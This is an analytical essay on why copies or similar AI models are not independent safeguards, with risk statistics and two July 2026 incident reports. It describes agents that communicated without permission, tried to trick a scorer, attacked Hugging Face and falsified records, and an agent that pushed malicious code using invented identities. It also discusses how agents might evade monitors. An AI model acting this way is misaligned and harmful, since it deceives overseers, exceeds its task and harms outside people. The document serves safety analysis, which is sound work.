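Companies now use language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, to check the output of other language models. They also run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a command line. Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors, so a checker that is a copy of the agent it checks, or that had similar training, is not an independent safeguard.

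Suppose a model reviews an agent's actions and misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. If copies of the model failed independently, three copies would all miss only one harmful action in 1,000. But copies have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's responses. Given the same input, their answers differ only because language models choose their words partly at random. If the model always misses 8 per cent of harmful actions and misses the other 2 per cent by chance, all three copies will still miss those 8 per cent.

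Models from different companies have different weights, but their developers train them with similar methods and on much of the same text. Two studies from 2025 measured how much the models' errors overlap.

### Errors that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two sets of published answers, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. On average, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first set and 60 per cent in the second. If models picked wrong answers at random, those rates would be 12.7 and 33 per cent.

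In the first set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. In the second set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee two different models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

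These figures describe cases where both models are wrong. They matter for any check that compares answers, because two models with the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other. They don't give the probability that both models are wrong, which an analyst needs for a fault tree.

An older measure, error consistency, comes closer. Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results would match on 82 per cent. If the results actually match on 91 per cent, the error consistency is

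(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Zero means independence and one means that the models always fail together. For two models of equal accuracy, this number is the ordinary correlation ρ between their errors, and if each fails with probability p,

P(both fail) = p^2 + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each fail on 10 per cent of questions (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their failures is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both fail on 5.5 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. When p is very small, ρ is roughly the chance that the second model fails given that the first has, so it plays the same role as β does for pumps.

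Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy produces by chance.

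Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether the answers of 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Because better models might deserve better marks, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had scored 41 per cent and the larger one 51 per cent.

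Faulty answer keys could explain some of the overlap between accurate models. If the key is wrong and both models give the right answer, they appear to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues also warn that their findings are correlational and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Neither study covers the agents of 2026. Both are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't give a value of ρ for two agents on a long task.

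Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants, so an applicant gets no interview only if every employer rejects them. With 20 employers who rank applicants independently and at random, the chance of this is 0.75^20, or 0.3 per cent. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Multiplying the rejection rates would have underestimated this share by a factor of more than 60, although some of the shared rejections were presumably correct because the applicants were unsuitable.

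### The July 2026 incident

Models that answer exam questions have no contact with one another, but agents that can exchange messages may also fail together because one passes a discovery to the rest. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark it was using to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

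METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code in Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

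An analyst who gave each of the 1,200 agents an independent one-in-1,000 chance of joining such an attack would have expected about one attacker. The agents had several causes in common:

- About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.
- According to OpenAI, the research model had trained during a period when agents were already leaving one another messages without permission.
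- Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are like this.
- Once the agents could communicate, they shared what they found and assigned one another work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

Participation in the attack was about 20 per cent until one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. It then rose quickly, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined.

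Other safeguards at OpenAI failed too. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board but decided not to stop the run. The company noticed the July activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. One lesson in its report is that controls must be "robust and independent of one another".

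The investigation also relied on one of the two models it was investigating. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and gave much of the analysis to copies of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the copy that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis agent had made the behaviour sound too concerning. The investigators found no evidence that either had lied, but they could not rule out deception in the analysis. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though every case they found was a small and obvious test.

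### How many observations 1,200 agents provide

Observations that depend on one another contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose that n agents each have the same chance of misbehaving and that the correlation between any two is ρ. If σ^2 is the variance for one agent, the variance of the average over all n is

σ^2 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent agents it would be σ^2 / n. The effective sample size is the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise average:

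n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, 1,200 agents count as 1,200 / 600.5, or about two, independent agents. The table gives values for other correlations, and its last column gives the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of misbehaviour if none occurred in 1,200 runs, based on the effective number of runs.

| Correlation between agents | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour |
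|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 546 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% |

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, weakens the bound more than tenfold. Running more copies hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, a million agents provide no more evidence than 100 independent agents would.

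The bounds are approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average and the correlation, ρ, does not fully determine the pattern of failures. Two groups of agents can have the same ρ even if one tends to fail in small clusters and the other nearly all at once. The multiple-Greek-letter model addresses the same problem for pumps.

Measuring ρ requires many separate experiments, and the July incident was only one. About 90 per cent of the agents took part. This could happen if each agent would join such an attack nine times in ten, whatever the others did, or if nearly all agents join in one experiment out of 50 and none join in the other 49. Participation rose from 20 per cent after one agent's discovery, which favours a shared cause but is not enough to estimate ρ.

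Suppose a company runs 100 batches of 20 agents, with no contact between batches, and 5 per cent of all agents misbehave. If they do so independently, about 36 batches will have no misbehaviour and practically none will have more than five misbehaving agents. If all 20 agents misbehave in five batches and none do in the other 95, the correlation within a batch is one. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the rate doesn't show whether agents misbehave together, which is what an analyst most needs to know. Batches that share a model and a faulty task are not fully independent, even without contact, so the company would also have to vary the model and the tasks.

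### Whether the failure was deliberate

OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation, and in a summary of its findings it describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions concern what the company wanted. Whether the agents acted deliberately depends on what they were trying to do, and the evidence for that is their behaviour and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Words such as "aim" and "believe" are shorthand for this evidence, not claims about consciousness.

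Early reports, including Fortune (2026), said the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been little use to them.

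After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, agents concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any result obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief and passed it on to newcomers. Their attempt to get around the supposed check led to their attack on Hugging Face.

The agents chose actions because those actions would defeat safeguards, and tried something else when one failed. For a probability estimate, this matters more than whether they wanted to harm Hugging Face. Their written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Because they shared an aim and defeated several safeguards together, the incident was a coordinated deliberate failure, even though the harm was a means rather than the goal. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*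 makes a similar point, that agents need no agenda of their own to cause damage. A model of accidental common causes would predict the next such failure poorly, as it would for sabotage.

The attempt rate is easier to estimate for AI agents than for human saboteurs, as long as the agents behave in experiments as they would elsewhere. Human saboteurs act on grievances, politics or money, which a plant's operator can hardly control and nobody can vary in an experiment. In July the agents' attempts to cheat usually began with an impossible task, and the company chooses the tasks. It can run the same model on solvable and unsolvable tasks and compare how often agents break the rules.

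### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. It gave agents a security challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

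The 19 actions came from 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 15 per cent. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 16 per cent, but that treats the actions as separate incidents, which AISI says they were not. Most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and an agent that has invented one false identity is likely to invent another.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The interval was calculated as if the runs were independent, so it is too narrow. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, the 122 runs would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. There is only one event here for estimating how often a whole evaluation leads to an incident, and the estimate would also require knowing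 how many comparable evaluations AISI has run and how closely it examined them. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

The overall rate also combines seven models that behaved very differently. The table separates them, again treating runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
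| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

At each model's own rate, the 122 runs would have included about 26 with unsanctioned actions if AISI had used only Mythos 5, and three or four if it had used only GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of 8 per cent therefore depends on how many runs each model got, and is not the rate for any one model.

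Applying even the separate rates elsewhere would be risky. AISI had switched off filters that the public versions of these models have. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Correcting such prompts would probably lower the rate, though not to zero, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI has not established when the agents believed they were in a simulation, so their behaviour in ordinary use could be better or worse. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely unsanctioned actions are in other contexts.

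An AI model's failure record is also a weak prior for a new model that is more capable and was trained differently. By contrast, a pump that a plant installs next year will be much like this year's, so the failure record carries over. Sometimes testing has to stop altogether. OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind most of the July attack and closed it to its own researchers, so nobody can run it again to find out how often it would do the same thing.

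### Attempts to calculate the risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of PRA for AI systems. Assessors first search systematically for hazards. They then model the pathways from a hazard to a harm, working forwards from causes and backwards from consequences, and document their reasoning and uncertainty. A workbook guides them through the process.

When assessors multiply probabilities along a pathway, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose that an agent attempts something forbidden in 8 per cent of runs, a monitor misses 10 per cent of attempts, network controls fail 1 per cent of the time, and staff react too late 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives a probability of 8 in a million per run. But an attempt that gets past the monitor probably comes from an unusually capable or careful agent. If such an agent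 also defeats the network controls half the time, and staff then react too late half the time, the probability is 2 in 1,000, which is 250 times higher.

A company can check the first steps against its logs by counting how often the monitor and the network controls fail together. But logs from separate runs can't show what happens when agents share a discovery, so the company also has to test many agents together. When agents run together, the number that fail matters as well as the chance that at least one does.

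*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. For each prompt in a sample, researchers estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that prompt with the behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in the sample to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 among 100 prompts, 10^-5 among 1,000 and 10^-4 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, a million prompts will include one with a probability of about 10^-2. Running each of the 10,000 prompts once would have had only about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, so extrapolation gets much more information from the same sample. Like estimating the frequency of very large terrorist attacks from smaller ones, it depends on the shape of the tail.

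The forecast is also valid only if the prompts in real use are drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample. Researchers can test the extrapolation by forecasting from a small sample and then running a much larger one. But this test would not validate the extrapolation for a user who searches for the worst prompt, or for agents that write prompts for one another. In July, one agent's discovery became an input for hundreds of others within hours, so the inputs that led to the attack were not independent.

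A safety case is broader than either method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might argue that its agents rarely attempt anything harmful, that a monitor would catch most attempts, and that containment would hold if the monitor failed. Each claim may have good evidence, but the combined argument is much stronger than its parts only if the claims would not all be wrong for the same reason. If the monitor and the agent belong to the same model family, a flaw in their training could undermine the first two claims together. The chance that the argument is wrong in this way may exceed the risk that the developer calculates.

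OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the July activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this, but they think the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI can test its claim by running the guardrails on the July transcripts, but the agents in those transcripts were not trying to evade these guardrails. They were already working on ways to falsify their records for a scorer they only imagined, so agents that faced a real monitor might have tried to deceive it too.

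A better test would run the agents and the monitor together, give the agents a reason to evade the monitor, and count how often every layer fails in the same run. The developer would have to vary the models, tasks and instructions as widely as possible. If it runs thousands of copies under one set of conditions and the correlation between them is 0.01, they are equivalent to at most 100 independent runs. Even if the safeguards never all failed together in that test, the developer could claim only that they do so less than about 3 per cent of the time.
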